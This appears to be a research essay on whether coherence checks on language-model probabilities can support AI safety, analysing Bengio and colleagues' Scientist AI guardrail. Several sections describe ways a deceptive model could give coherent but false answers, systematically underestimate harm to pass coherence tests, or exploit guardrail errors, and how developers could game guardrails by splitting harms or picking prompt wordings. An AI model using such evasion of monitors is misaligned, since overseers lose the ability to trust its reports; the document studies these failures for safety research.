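Splitting a harm into more possible routes may raise its total estimated probability. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) reports that people's estimates for the parts of an event add up to more than their estimate for the whole, and that the excess grows with the number of parts. Random error is enough to explain this pattern. Suppose a person estimates an event's probability by recalling past cases, and misremembers whether it happened in 1% of them. An event that happened in 20% of the cases gets an average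 estimate of 0.206, but five equally likely parts of it get 0.049 each, or 0.246 in total. The estimates for an event and its negation still add up to 1 on average, so checking that sum would not reveal the problem.

A language model that never gave a possible harm a probability below 0.001 would show a similar effect, because each extra route to harm would add at least 0.001 to the total. But the direction of the error can differ between models, as it did between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 in Potash's tests.

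Repairing the answers automatically does not remove this freedom. With four routes at 0.001 each, replacing the model's answers with the nearest coherent ones raises the direct estimate from 0.0008 to 0.00144, so the guardrail blocks the action. If the developer instead splits the harm into 16 routes and the model gives each 0.00025, again totaling 0.004, the repair spreads the correction over 17 answers instead of five. The direct estimate then rises only to 0.00099, and the guardrail allows the action.

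Someone can also bias a result by asking a question in several wordings and picking the most convenient answer, whereas averaging the answers would reduce noise. Suppose rewording shifts a model's answers by about 0.64 in log-odds, the rewording noise that Potash estimated for Claude Haiku 5.5. If the shifts follow a bell curve, the lowest of ten answers would typically be 0.98 below the average in log-odds. A harm that the model puts at 0.002 on average would then appear as 0.00075, below the limit of 0.001. With GPT-6.1 Sol's noise of 0.16, the lowest answer would be about 0.0016, still above the limit. These figures are only illustrative, because Potash measured noise in the gap between direct and rebuilt answers, not in answers about rare harms.

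Instructions can change answers too. Yamin and colleagues told models to use Bayesian reasoning when estimating the chance of disease. This typically changed the answers by 0.14 for both versions of GPT-5, 0.20 for DeepSeek R1 and 0.27 for Llama-4 Scout. When the original prompt was repeated, answers typically varied by only 0.09 to 0.11.

A seemingly harmless change to the instructions can affect coherence. Andrews and Sarkar found that forecasts of the next day's return were more coherent when the prompt's introduction mentioned the next three days than when it mentioned the next two. Asking about an event and its negation together also made the answers more coherent, but asking about less closely related events together made them less coherent. A developer could therefore group questions in a way that passes a coherence test, even if users will ask them separately. Andrews and Sarkar did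 not test whether such changes could push an answer in a chosen direction.

A model can give different probabilities for similar questions without being inconsistent. Some of Potash's items distinguish the chance of an outcome when a treatment is observed from the chance when someone imposes it. Suppose one production line makes weak batteries and its customers tend to use fast chargers. Fast-charged batteries will then fail more often, even if fast charging does no harm. "How likely is a fast-charged battery to fail?" and "How likely is this battery to fail if we fast-charge it?" therefore have different correct answers, and someone can pick whichever answer suits them without exploiting any incoherence.

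The most extensive evidence of the effect of such a search comes from labels rather than probabilities. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from 21 social science studies, using 18 models and several wordings of each prompt. They ran a statistical test on each set of labels and compared the result with that from the original labels. A typical hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

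By choosing among these models and wordings, a dishonest researcher could have found a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had no real effect. They could also have hidden 98.1% of the real effects and reversed the direction of 68.3%. Even honest researchers making a reasonable choice of model and prompt would have reached a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models tested and half the time with small ones. As in the guardrail example, results near the threshold were the least reliable, with error rates approaching 70% when the p-value was close to 0.05.

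The choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in honest researchers' risk of error, so careful wording offers little protection. A dishonest researcher can still pick a generally sound prompt because it gives the desired result in the case at hand. Baumann and colleagues add that nobody can reliably detect this selection afterwards. They recommend that researchers register the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried.

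## What inconsistency reveals about wrong or dishonest answers

Consistency checks can be run without knowing outcomes, so they would be especially useful if incoherence indicated that answers were wrong and coherence indicated that they were accurate or honest. The evidence supports treating a high incoherence score as a warning, but a low score offers little reassurance.

### Incoherence as a sign of error

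In the stock-market study, the more coherent models were usually also more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared error of a model's probabilities. Across 15 models, Brier scores and arbitrage profits had a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some models may also have seen the test period's returns during training. A model that had memorized the outcomes would be both accurate and coherent, which would strengthen the correlation even if accuracy and coherence were unrelated in real forecasts.

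Incoherence and error are related partly by arithmetic, because a model's total squared error includes at least the squared distance from its answers to the nearest coherent ones. Mistral Small 3.2 had an average arbitrage profit of 0.199 on sets of 14 questions, so incoherence alone adds at least 0.199²/14, or about 0.003, to its Brier score. The best and worst models' Brier scores differed by only 0.019.

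The relation between inconsistency and accuracy also depends on the rule being checked. Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters' Brier scores with their inconsistency on each of ten rules. For the rule linking a conditional probability to a joint one, the correlation was 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the negation rule, it was 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters with worse negation errors tended to be slightly more accurate. Combining all ten rules gave correlations of 0.62 and 0.49. Error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with Brier scores almost as strongly, at 0.55 and 0.38. Much of the relation may therefore exist because better models do better at everything.

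Comparing different answers from the same model avoids this problem. Potash knew the correct probability for every item, so he could compare the gap between a model's direct and rebuilt answers with the error in the direct answer. Within each of the seven models, the gap and the error had a rank correlation between 0.40 and 0.62. When the gap was above 0.5 in log-odds, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was at most 0.1.

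Some of this correlation is also unavoidable, because the gap can't exceed the sum of the two answers' errors. If the direct answer is 0.2 too high and the rebuilt one is 0.3 too low, the gap is 0.5. Even if the two errors were unrelated and followed bell curves of equal width, the gap and the direct error would have a rank correlation of about 0.37. The rest of the correlation may come from hard items, which tend to make both errors large.

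A gap of 0.5 proves that at least one of the two answers is wrong by 0.25 or more (about six percentage points for probabilities near 0.5), but it doesn't show which one. When the gap was above 0.5, the rebuilt answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. Always using the rebuilt answer would therefore improve most of Gemini's flagged answers but make most of Haiku's worse.

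Small gaps did not guarantee accuracy. When the gap was at most 0.1, the models' direct answers were still off by an average of 0.21 to 0.41 in log-odds, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points for probabilities near 0.5. Some of that error reflects how the models interpreted words such as "usually", because the correct answer depended on a number the models were not given.

### What answers alone can prove about calibration

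Neither coherence nor calibration guarantees the other, but some patterns of answers are impossible for a calibrated model. Kato calculates the smallest calibration error compatible with a model's answers and the logical relations between the questions. He calls such a lower bound a certificate, because it proves without using any outcomes that the calibration error is at least that large.

His main example can be told as a story about the weather. A model answers questions about rain and no rain on four equally common kinds of day:

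| Kind of day | Probability of rain | Probability of no rain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The provable error depends on how we group the days before comparing answers with frequencies. If we put all days in one group, both answers average 0.5. They would be right on average if it rained on half of the days, so the provable error is zero.

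The usual definition of calibration groups days by the answer to one question at a time. If it never rains on days of kinds 1 and 3 and always rains on the others, the answers about rain are perfect. The no-rain answer of 0.50 is also calibrated, because it covers kinds 1 and 2, and half of those days are dry. But the no-rain answers of 0.75 and 0.25 should have been 1 and 0. Each is off by 0.25, and together they cover half of the days, so the average error is 1/8 for the no-rain question and 1/16 over both questions.

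No other pattern of weather would give a smaller error. On days of kind 3, for example, the answers add up to 0.75, but the true frequencies must add up to 1. More rain on those days would reduce the error in the no-rain answer but increase the error in the rain answer by at least as much.

A stricter definition groups days by both answers at once, which separates all four kinds of day. The errors on the two questions must then add up to at least the difference between the two answers' sum and 1. That difference averages 3/8, or 3/16 per question, which is also the average distance from coherence per question. Under the usual definition, an auditor who reported that distance as the model's calibration error would report three times the error that the answers prove.

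A certificate of zero means only that the answers do not rule out calibration. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.7 every day and answers no other question, its certificate is zero because it would be calibrated in a place where it rains on 70% of days. The certificate would still be zero in a desert, where 0.7 is far too high, because it depends only on the model's answers.

Inconsistency between a model's probabilities shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one. If a model always gives 0.8 to rain and 0.8 to no rain, its average error over the two questions is at least 0.3. Either answer could still be perfectly calibrated, in which case the other would be off by 0.6.

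The exact certificate also has a practical defect, because tiny changes in the answers can make it jump. Suppose only the first two kinds of day occur, equally often, and the no-rain answers are 0.499 and 0.501 instead of both being 0.50. The two answers are no longer in the same group, so their errors cannot cancel out, and the provable error is 0.2505. Rounding the answers to two decimal places puts them back in one group and reduces the certificate to zero.

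Kato solves this by betting against the model with stakes that can change only gradually as its answers change. A bettor then has to treat 0.499 and 0.501 almost alike, so the certificate varies smoothly, but it is also weaker. If the stake can change by at most 0.1 when the answer changes by 0.01, the certificate in this example is only 0.0025. Kato proves that no smooth certificate can guarantee a fixed fraction of the exact one. However, his smooth certificate is positive whenever the exact one is, provided there is enough data to calculate it.

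He tested the method on four text classifiers, using news items and encyclopedia entries. All seven certificates he had registered in advance were positive, from 0.029 for Jev on news to 0.194 for Qwen3.5-4B on encyclopedia entries. He left out Jev on encyclopedia entries after a pilot with 200 texts gave a certificate of zero. The certificates, computed from the answers alone, were between about half and nine tenths of the calibration errors he estimated using the correct labels.

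Replacing a model's answers with the nearest coherent ones removes this evidence. Every certificate is then zero, but Kato shows that the calibration error can be higher than before. An evaluator should therefore measure incoherence before anyone adjusts the answers.

### Coherent falsehoods

Coherent answers can be wrong on purpose as well as by accident. Suppose a model estimates a probability of 0.9 that a valve in a chemical plant is stuck open, but its training has led it to report 0.1. It also estimates that an alarm would sound with a probability of 0.8 if the valve were open and 0.05 if it were closed. Its honest probability of an alarm is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725. To match the false report, it only has to swap the weights and answer 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125. Both sets of answers are perfectly coherent, and the false one takes no more calculation than the honest one.

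Paul Christiano and colleagues described a similar danger in 2021. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) recounts their distinction between a "direct translator", which reports what a model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. If a faulty sensor makes the plant look safe, the simulator describes a safe plant. Its answers are coherent whenever the judge's conclusions would be. Consistency checks cannot rule out such a predictor, so the safety case for Scientist AI needs a separate argument that dangerous predictors are rare.

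Some researchers have hoped that consistency could locate the truth inside a model even when its answers are false. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method called contrast-consistent search in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They took yes-or-no questions, added "Yes" to one copy of each and "No" to another, and trained a probe on the network's activations for both. If the probe gives the first text a probability p and the second q, its loss is

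(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. The method uses no correct answers. It relies on the idea that few features of a language model other than truth would be consistent in this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this idea is wrong. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing the word "banana", a probe has a loss of zero if it gives p = 1 and q = 0 when the property is present, and p = 0 and q = 1 when it is absent. When they added "banana" or "shed" at random to prompts about film reviews, the probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many probes instead perfectly separated the prompts by which word had been added. When the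 prompts included the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes learned her opinion. A simpler method without the consistency term made similar predictions, which suggests that consistency had contributed little to the original success.

A later paper, *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), supports this diagnosis. It notes that every yes-or-no property should satisfy the negation rule. It tested contrast-consistent search from 30 random starting points on each of nine datasets and found that the method did not reliably produce good probes on all of them.

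*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses consistency differently, and with more success. Its method searches for true-or-false labels that a model can predict from one another and that obey simple rules, for example that two different answers to a question cannot both be true. On tests of common misconceptions and school mathematics, models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on the correct ones.

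The method's logical rules mainly blocked useless solutions, such as giving every item the same label. Its results depended more on mutual predictability, which favors any concept the model already represents clearly. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. Consistency proves little by itself. In their human comparison, people who guessed which of two blog posts a man had written gave perfectly consistent labels but were right only 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the method.

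In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of such methods when another feature was more prominent than truth. Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random, reduced most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the tense of a solution usually reduced accuracy by less than two points. Nearly all the methods sorted statements by politicians and others by political leaning, even when the prompt was about factual accuracy. Many were also about as confident about political value judgments as about mathematics.

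In a real application, nobody would have the correct answers needed to notice such failures. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method for detecting AI lawbreaking could therefore fail unnoticed until the failure became catastrophic. They tested fairly simple consistency rules and did not include scheming models, which might deliberately interfere with the search. Richer rules could exclude more false features, but not a complete and coherent account of a false world.

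### Whether a false story is hard to keep consistent

Careless or random answers will probably fail consistency checks. Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster would struggle to pass many kinds of check without a consistent model of the world. A false account can also be hard to maintain, because a liar has to remember what was said and fit every new answer to it, whereas an honest witness can simply describe what happened. But a deceptive AI may have a consistent model of the world and answer from an altered copy of it, as in the valve example.

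How hard it is for a model to keep a lie consistent across conversations depends partly on how it arrives at the lie. If it invents one in each conversation, with no shared memory, its stories will probably conflict. If it follows a fixed rule, such as describing what the supervisor expects to find, it can tell the same story in every conversation without coordination.

GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when it saw all 14 stock questions together, so a model that sees a whole list could probably keep a false story consistent just as easily. An interrogator should therefore ask related questions in separate conversations, without revealing which ones will be compared. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a system that automates part of this process. It extracts claims from a model's explanation of an answer, writes yes-or-no questions about them, and compares the model's replies with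 those the explanation implies. A mismatch shows that the explanation does not describe how the model answers other questions, but the cause may be confusion rather than deceit.

Inconsistency in honest answers makes deceit harder to detect. If lying added 0.1 in log-odds to a model's average gap on Potash's items, GPT-6.1 Sol's gap of 0.08 would more than double, but the change would be hard to notice in Claude Haiku 5.5, whose gap is already 0.37. A fair test would compare a model's incoherence when it answers questions honestly with its incoherence when it answers the same questions while hiding a fact it knows. Paleka and colleagues did not run such a test, so their expectation remains plausible but unproven for deceptive models.

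Facts that the model cannot change make lying harder. Suppose the alarm at the chemical plant has sounded. By Bayes' theorem, the model's false story implies a probability of 0.08/0.125 = 0.64 that the valve is open. To keep reporting 0.1, the model would have to claim that the alarm is equally likely to sound whether the valve is open or closed. An engineer could check that claim against past alarms. Each additional record forces the model either to move towards the truth or to tell another lie that someone can check. This pressure is weakest on questions without reliable records.

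Another approach is to look for signs of lying inside the model. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes probes that read a model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about whether its last message was a lie. For the median model, the best wording of the question gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. Asking whether the last answer was honest or truthful gave 0.79. Such a probe does not depend on the model contradicting itself, but with an average error rate of 18%, it cannot settle whether any particular answer is honest.

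## The Scientist AI safety argument and where tolerance enters it

Scientist AI is a proposed system whose safety depends on a model that estimates probabilities honestly. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and the nonprofit LawZero is now building and testing its parts. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a formal safety argument for the model, which they call the Predictor. The Predictor should approximate a single coherent distribution, but they accept that it "will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution". Their argument therefore has to hold despite some error, including some incoherence.

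### The Predictor and its target

The Predictor estimates whether statements are true, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". Most text shows only what people have claimed, so the developers first convert the training data into two kinds of record. A direct measurement, a proven theorem or the output of a program becomes a statement of fact. Nearly everything else becomes a record that someone made a claim. For example, a web page asserting that the Earth is flat becomes a record that its author claimed this, and the Predictor has to estimate from all the records whether the claim is true.

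The target is a Bayesian posterior, Pₙ, formed by conditioning a prior distribution over possible worlds on the n records in the training data. Each possible world makes every statement either true or false. Pₙ is coherent, but it can be wrong about the world if the data are poor. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if it aims at Pₙ and ignores the effects of its answers, so an honest Predictor can be mistaken.

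The Predictor is a neural network that estimates one probability at a time, either directly or by averaging over explanations. Suppose its direct estimate of the probability that restarting a chemical plant will cause an accident is 0.02. For the averaged estimate, a second model, the Explainer, generates unobserved statements that may matter, such as that a valve is stuck open. Suppose the Predictor assigns this statement a probability of 0.1, and assigns an accident a probability of 0.3 if the valve is stuck open and 0.005 if it is not. The averaged estimate is then 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0345.

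Under Pₙ, the two methods would agree by the law of total probability, the rule that Potash tested in ordinary models. Bengio and colleagues use the same symbol, Q(y | x), for either answer to question y in context x, so their argument does not specify which answer to use when the two differ. If the limit on risk were 0.03, the direct answer would permit the restart and the averaged one would block it. The average also varies by chance, because the system samples possible explanations rather than using all of them. With 100 samples, the average would typically be off by about 0.009 in this example.

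### The training objective

Training is meant to minimize an objective, J, which must be zero when the Predictor matches Pₙ on every permitted question and positive otherwise. Bengio and colleagues state this requirement but do not give a formula for J. They expect J to penalize inconsistency. If the Explainer produces an argument that does not support its conclusion, the probabilities of the steps will conflict with the probability of the conclusion, and J will rise. J must also measure how well the probabilities fit the data and the prior, because a distribution that ignored the data would still be perfectly consistent.

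Training must not reward or penalize the Predictor for what its answers cause. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who wants to predict the World Cup correctly and can do so by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game. The Predictor is still allowed to learn to forecast the effects of its own answers.

### The guardrail and its origin

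Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The software withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a limit, α. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor assigns this a probability of 55%. It also assigns a 30% probability to harm from releasing that figure, so the user gets no answer.

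Small errors can change such a decision. Suppose the posterior probability of a harm is 0.002 if the software answers and 0.001 if it does not. The difference in log-odds is 0.69, so a guardrail with α = 0.5 should withhold the answer. If the Predictor estimates the second probability as 0.0015, the difference falls to 0.29 and the guardrail releases the answer.

The idea of bounding harm with a posterior comes from an earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote could overlook a danger that only this member sees, but the highest probability of harm predicted by any member is at least as high as the correct member's.

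The theorem applies this idea to theories that remain plausible given the data. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least a fixed fraction of the combined posterior of that theory and all more probable ones. If the fraction is small enough compared with the true theory's prior, the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory is very likely to be at least as high as the true probability.

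For example, suppose three theories start out equally likely, and their posteriors after seeing the data are 0.700, 0.289 and 0.011. Under these theories, an action's probabilities of harm are 0.001, 0.01 and 0.40, respectively. With a fraction of 1%, the rule keeps all three theories, so the limit is 0.40. The theorem guarantees such limits with a probability of at least 95%. But if a learned model estimates the last two posteriors as 0.291 and 0.009, the rule drops the third theory and the limit falls to 0.01. The estimated posteriors still add up to 1, so they would pass a coherence check. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* lists the effect of approximation error as an open problem.

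The 2026 guardrail uses the Predictor's own estimate (about 0.008 in this example), which approximates an average over theories, rather than searching for the most cautious plausible theory. Its guarantee therefore applies to the risk according to the posterior, which may differ from the true risk.

### Accuracy, margins and abstention

Bengio and colleagues distinguish the propositions they prove from the claims they support with informal arguments. Their accuracy results assume that, as training continues, the Predictor comes arbitrarily close to the posterior on all but a vanishing share of the questions it will receive in use.

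From this they prove that unjustified confidence becomes rare. They choose a small number ρ and count a failure whenever the posterior is above ρ but the Predictor answers below ρ/2, or when it makes the corresponding mistake near 1. For example, if ρ is 0.02 and the posterior is 0.05, an answer of 0.004 is a failure. Every failure is an error larger than ρ/2, so failures become rare when errors of that size become rare.

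They also prove that when the data settle whether a statement is true, the Predictor can classify it about as well as the posterior would, given enough data and computation. Their broader claim that the Predictor is accurate depends on the further assumption that it interprets questions as people intend them.

These results describe what happens as training continues indefinitely, and they allow a finitely trained Predictor to be badly wrong about a few questions, which may be the dangerous ones. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* reports 10,000 runs of a simulated slot machine with ten levers, which exploded if a reward was too high. When the rule kept only a few theories, its limit was above the true probability of an explosion more often than the theorem guaranteed. This good overall record came from the less dangerous levers, and for levers with a true probability of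 0.5, the limit was usually too low.

An agent might also look for the guardrail's mistakes. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that neural networks will always make some, and that an agent much smarter than its guardrail could find actions that the guardrail wrongly judges safe.

A safety margin can allow for error. Suppose an action is acceptable only if the posterior probability of harm is below 0.01. If the Predictor's answer is always within 0.003 of that probability, the guardrail can safely accept answers below 0.007. If the error may be as large as 0.01, no answer is low enough and the guardrail must block every action. Bengio and colleagues propose making the margin proportional to the approximation error and abstaining when uncertainty is large.

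This requires knowing how large the error may be, but Bengio and colleagues leave measuring it to future work. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the system would estimate a confidence interval around each probability and could reject questions when its confidence was too low. But a learned model would also produce those intervals, so they could be too narrow on the same questions where the probabilities are wrong.

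### The safety theorem

Training may produce many imperfect Predictors on the way to the posterior and may never reach it. The safety theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous one. A Predictor is dangerous if using it with its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, computed from the posterior, by more than a chosen limit compared with never answering. This limit covers the whole period of use, whereas α applies to one answer.

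Bengio and colleagues group possible Predictors into bands with similar values of J. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. Let C be a limit on how many times larger training can make this share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

The proof is that after training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is also at most C × R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is a billion instead, the bound is 1, which doesn't exclude any probability.

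The theorem thus leaves open how large C and R are. Bengio and colleagues argue that their product should be small but acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either number in practice. They also assume that the posterior itself would be safe behind the guardrail and that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer it towards harm.

The posterior could be unsafe even without such interference. As *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes, a model that predicts what cameras will show may not reveal what is happening, because someone may have tampered with the cameras. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* compares the theory that a variable shows whether harm has occurred with the theory that it shows whether anyone has recorded harm. Both theories are coherent, and they fit the data equally well until the recording first fails.

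Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. Their definition of a dangerous Predictor includes excess risk from any cause, but their argument that R is small applies only to harms that require many errors or very large ones. If one ordinary wrong answer can cause a disaster, dangerous Predictors may be common and the bound may be useless.

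The theorem sets no limit on how incoherent a Predictor can be. It covers Predictors in every band, and its proof uses no coherence test. Incoherence matters only because it contributes to J, which measures distance from the posterior.

### Why passing a coherence test is not enough

Because Pₙ belongs to the coherent set, the nearest coherent answers cannot be further from the Predictor's answers than Pₙ is:

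distance to the coherent set ≤ distance to Pₙ.

If distance is the largest change in any answer, the left side is the arbitrage profit. So a profit of 0.05 means that at least one answer differs from the posterior by at least 0.05, even if nobody can calculate the posterior.

Coherence tests can therefore refute a claimed margin. Suppose a developer claims that the Predictor's errors are at most 0.003. If five related answers have an arbitrage profit of 0.01, the claim is false for at least one of them. If many separate five-question sets are tested and one tenth of them have profits above 0.003, the claim is false for at least 2% of the questions.

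The inequality does not prove that a Predictor with a low arbitrage profit is accurate. Suppose the posterior probability of harm is 0.05, but the Predictor gives 0.004 to harm and 0.996 to no harm. Its answers add up to 1, so the arbitrage profit is zero, but each answer is wrong by 0.046. A guardrail that blocks actions with a probability of harm above 0.01 would allow this action if it used the Predictor's answer and block it if it used the posterior. Over a million such actions, the expected number of harmful outcomes is 4,000 according to the Predictor's answer and 50,000 according to the posterior.

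A coherence test measures how far such a pair of answers is from the line of coherent pairs, but not how far the nearest coherent pair is from the posterior. Suppose the Predictor had answered 0.014 and 0.996, which add up to 1.01. The nearest coherent pair is 0.009 and 0.991. By Pythagoras' theorem, the total squared error of 0.003412 is the sum of the squared distance to the line, 0.00005, and the squared distance from there along the line to the posterior, 0.003362. The test would detect only the first part, which is less than 2% of the total.

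Passing a coherence test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for accuracy. If all of a Predictor's answers are within 0.003 of the posterior, its arbitrage profit cannot exceed 0.003, but a Predictor with zero arbitrage profit can still have errors of any size. A safety margin requires an upper limit on the error, and a coherence test gives only a lower limit.

### Room for coordinated underestimates

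Asking more questions does not solve this problem. A Predictor could pass every coherence test by answering from a reweighted distribution, as in the earlier example of a false but coherent report about a valve. Suppose the reweighting shrinks the probability of every world in which the harm happens by the same factor, so that the harm's total probability falls from 0.05 to 0.004. Whatever evidence the Predictor then received, its odds of harm would be about one thirteenth of what they should be.

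Bengio and colleagues argue that a false reassurance must raise J if every step of its explanation is plausible but its conclusion is harmful. Checking the steps could expose a Predictor that lowered only its final answer, but not one that followed the reweighted distribution, whose steps and conclusions agree perfectly. Only the part of J that depends on the data and the prior could correct the second Predictor.

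Exact coherence thus allows systematic underestimates of harm. A tolerance also allows a Predictor to underestimate harm only on the guardrail's questions and match the posterior everywhere else. Suppose a guardrail blocks actions with a probability of harm above 0.001, and an agent proposes 1,000 actions, each with a posterior probability of harm of 0.003. The Predictor answers 0.0005 each time, so the guardrail allows them all. If the harms are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 95%. Yet every answer is within 0.0025 of the posterior, so no set of unconditional questions can give an arbitrage profit above 0.0025.

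The Predictor could pass even if it honestly answered 0.95 when asked whether any of the 1,000 actions would cause harm. That answer conflicts with its separate answers, which add up to only 0.5. But when the correction is spread over all 1,001 answers, each changes by just 0.00045. The changes total 0.45, so a limit on their sum would catch this conflict. That limit would catch nothing if the Predictor answered the overall question with 0.39, the figure its separate answers imply.

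Errors in the log-odds the guardrail uses can also accumulate across answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk, and suggest dividing a total risk budget among them. Suppose the budget allows the log-odds of harm to rise by 0.5 over 1,000 answers, or 0.0005 each, and the effects add up. If the Predictor underestimates each rise by 0.001, the total rise can reach 1.5, which multiplies the odds of harm by 4.5 instead of 1.65. The most coherent model in Potash's tests had an average gap of 0.08 in log-odds, 80 times that error.

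### Whether coordinated errors are rare

Bengio and colleagues argue that training is extremely unlikely to produce such a Predictor, because few of the many ways to be wrong would support a particular harmful outcome. They do not rely on coherence tests to exclude it. In their example, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm requires it to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of the Predictors in a band would make any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

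A geometric version of the argument treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension per question. If 100 of a million dimensions matter for a harm and every direction is equally likely, those 100 dimensions contain 0.01% of the squared error on average. By a bound in the paper's appendix, the chance that they contain 1% or more is below 10⁻⁷⁸⁰⁰.

The argument also depends on training not favoring the dangerous cases. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues observe that a randomly initialized network is unlikely to have a persistent goal, since pursuing one takes many coordinated choices. Training never rewards answers for their effects, so it does not directly favor acquiring such a goal. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, prediction is also likely to be easier to instill than most other objectives because it is simple.

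However, a neural network's errors are not independent. The same weights produce all its answers, so one bias can affect thousands of them. If one Predictor in 1,000 underestimated every harm enough to approve all the harmful replies, the dangerous share would be at least one in 1,000, however many replies the harm required. Such a bias can be simple and requires no goal or plan. In the reweighted distribution, for example, a single number controls how far the probability of harm is reduced.

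Bengio and colleagues recognize part of this problem, noting that dangerous Predictors may be much more common if the errors that matter for harm hardly change J. This is plausible for rare harms if J uses squared error, which hardly penalizes underestimates of small probabilities. A logarithmic penalty would give these underestimates more weight. It would add about 0.003 for answering 0.0005 instead of 0.003, compared with 0.005 for answering 0.55 instead of 0.50 on an everyday question. The case for a small R therefore depends on a formula they have not chosen and on how much weight J gives to safety questions, for which they require a minimum but give no figure.

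Training could also favor underestimates without rewarding harm. If serious accidents are rare in the data, a network that learns to predict "almost never" will fit most of the records well. The ban on rewarding consequences does not prevent this shortcut, because the network learns it from prediction alone. In the theorem, the shortcut would increase C. Bengio and colleagues expect such accidental effects to be limited, and suggest testing whether features visible during training, such as the size of the updates, help identify dangerous Predictors.

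The claim that R is small is hard to test because R describes random networks, and almost none of these are accurate enough to fall in the bands a well-trained Predictor would reach. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not confirm it, because the search might have missed some.

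## Choosing and justifying a tolerance

No AI laboratory, technical standard or published safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) appears to have set a limit on how incoherent a model's probabilities may be. The limit α in the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose applies to predicted harm, not to disagreement between predictions. Kato reports that TypeSafe's documentation for its decision model Jev showed a question and its negation with probabilities that added up to 1.19, and that the company advised users not to expect the model's answers to separate questions to satisfy arithmetic identities. The company later removed the examples.

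Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when their market-maker metric reaches 0.01, but they chose that limit for a benchmark, not for deciding whether a system is safe. Dragonevskiy sets a limit, ε, on the profit that bets on at most k related questions can guarantee. This limit has the form of a tolerance, but Dragonevskiy does not specify its value. The procedure below for choosing a value combines these and other published ideas. It is not an established method, and nobody appears to have tried it on a real system.

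Confidence in a safety argument is generally hard to quantify. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports this difficulty for an argument that a model is unable to help with cyberattacks, but adds that producing such estimates can still improve the safety case. Deriving a tolerance should have a similar benefit, because the developer has to state which decision depends on the model's answers.

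### What to fix in advance

Before testing a model, the evaluator has to choose the questions, how to elicit answers, how to measure incoherence, how to combine the results, and what to do if the model fails. A developer who makes any of these choices after testing can pick the options that let the model pass.

The questions should include those the guardrail will use and others whose answers could contradict the answers to those. For restarting a chemical plant, they might ask for the probability of an accident, of no accident, and of each way an accident could happen, and include reworded versions of these questions. A tolerance chosen for pairs of answers does not apply to a set of 14, because the arbitrage profit can grow with the number of answers.

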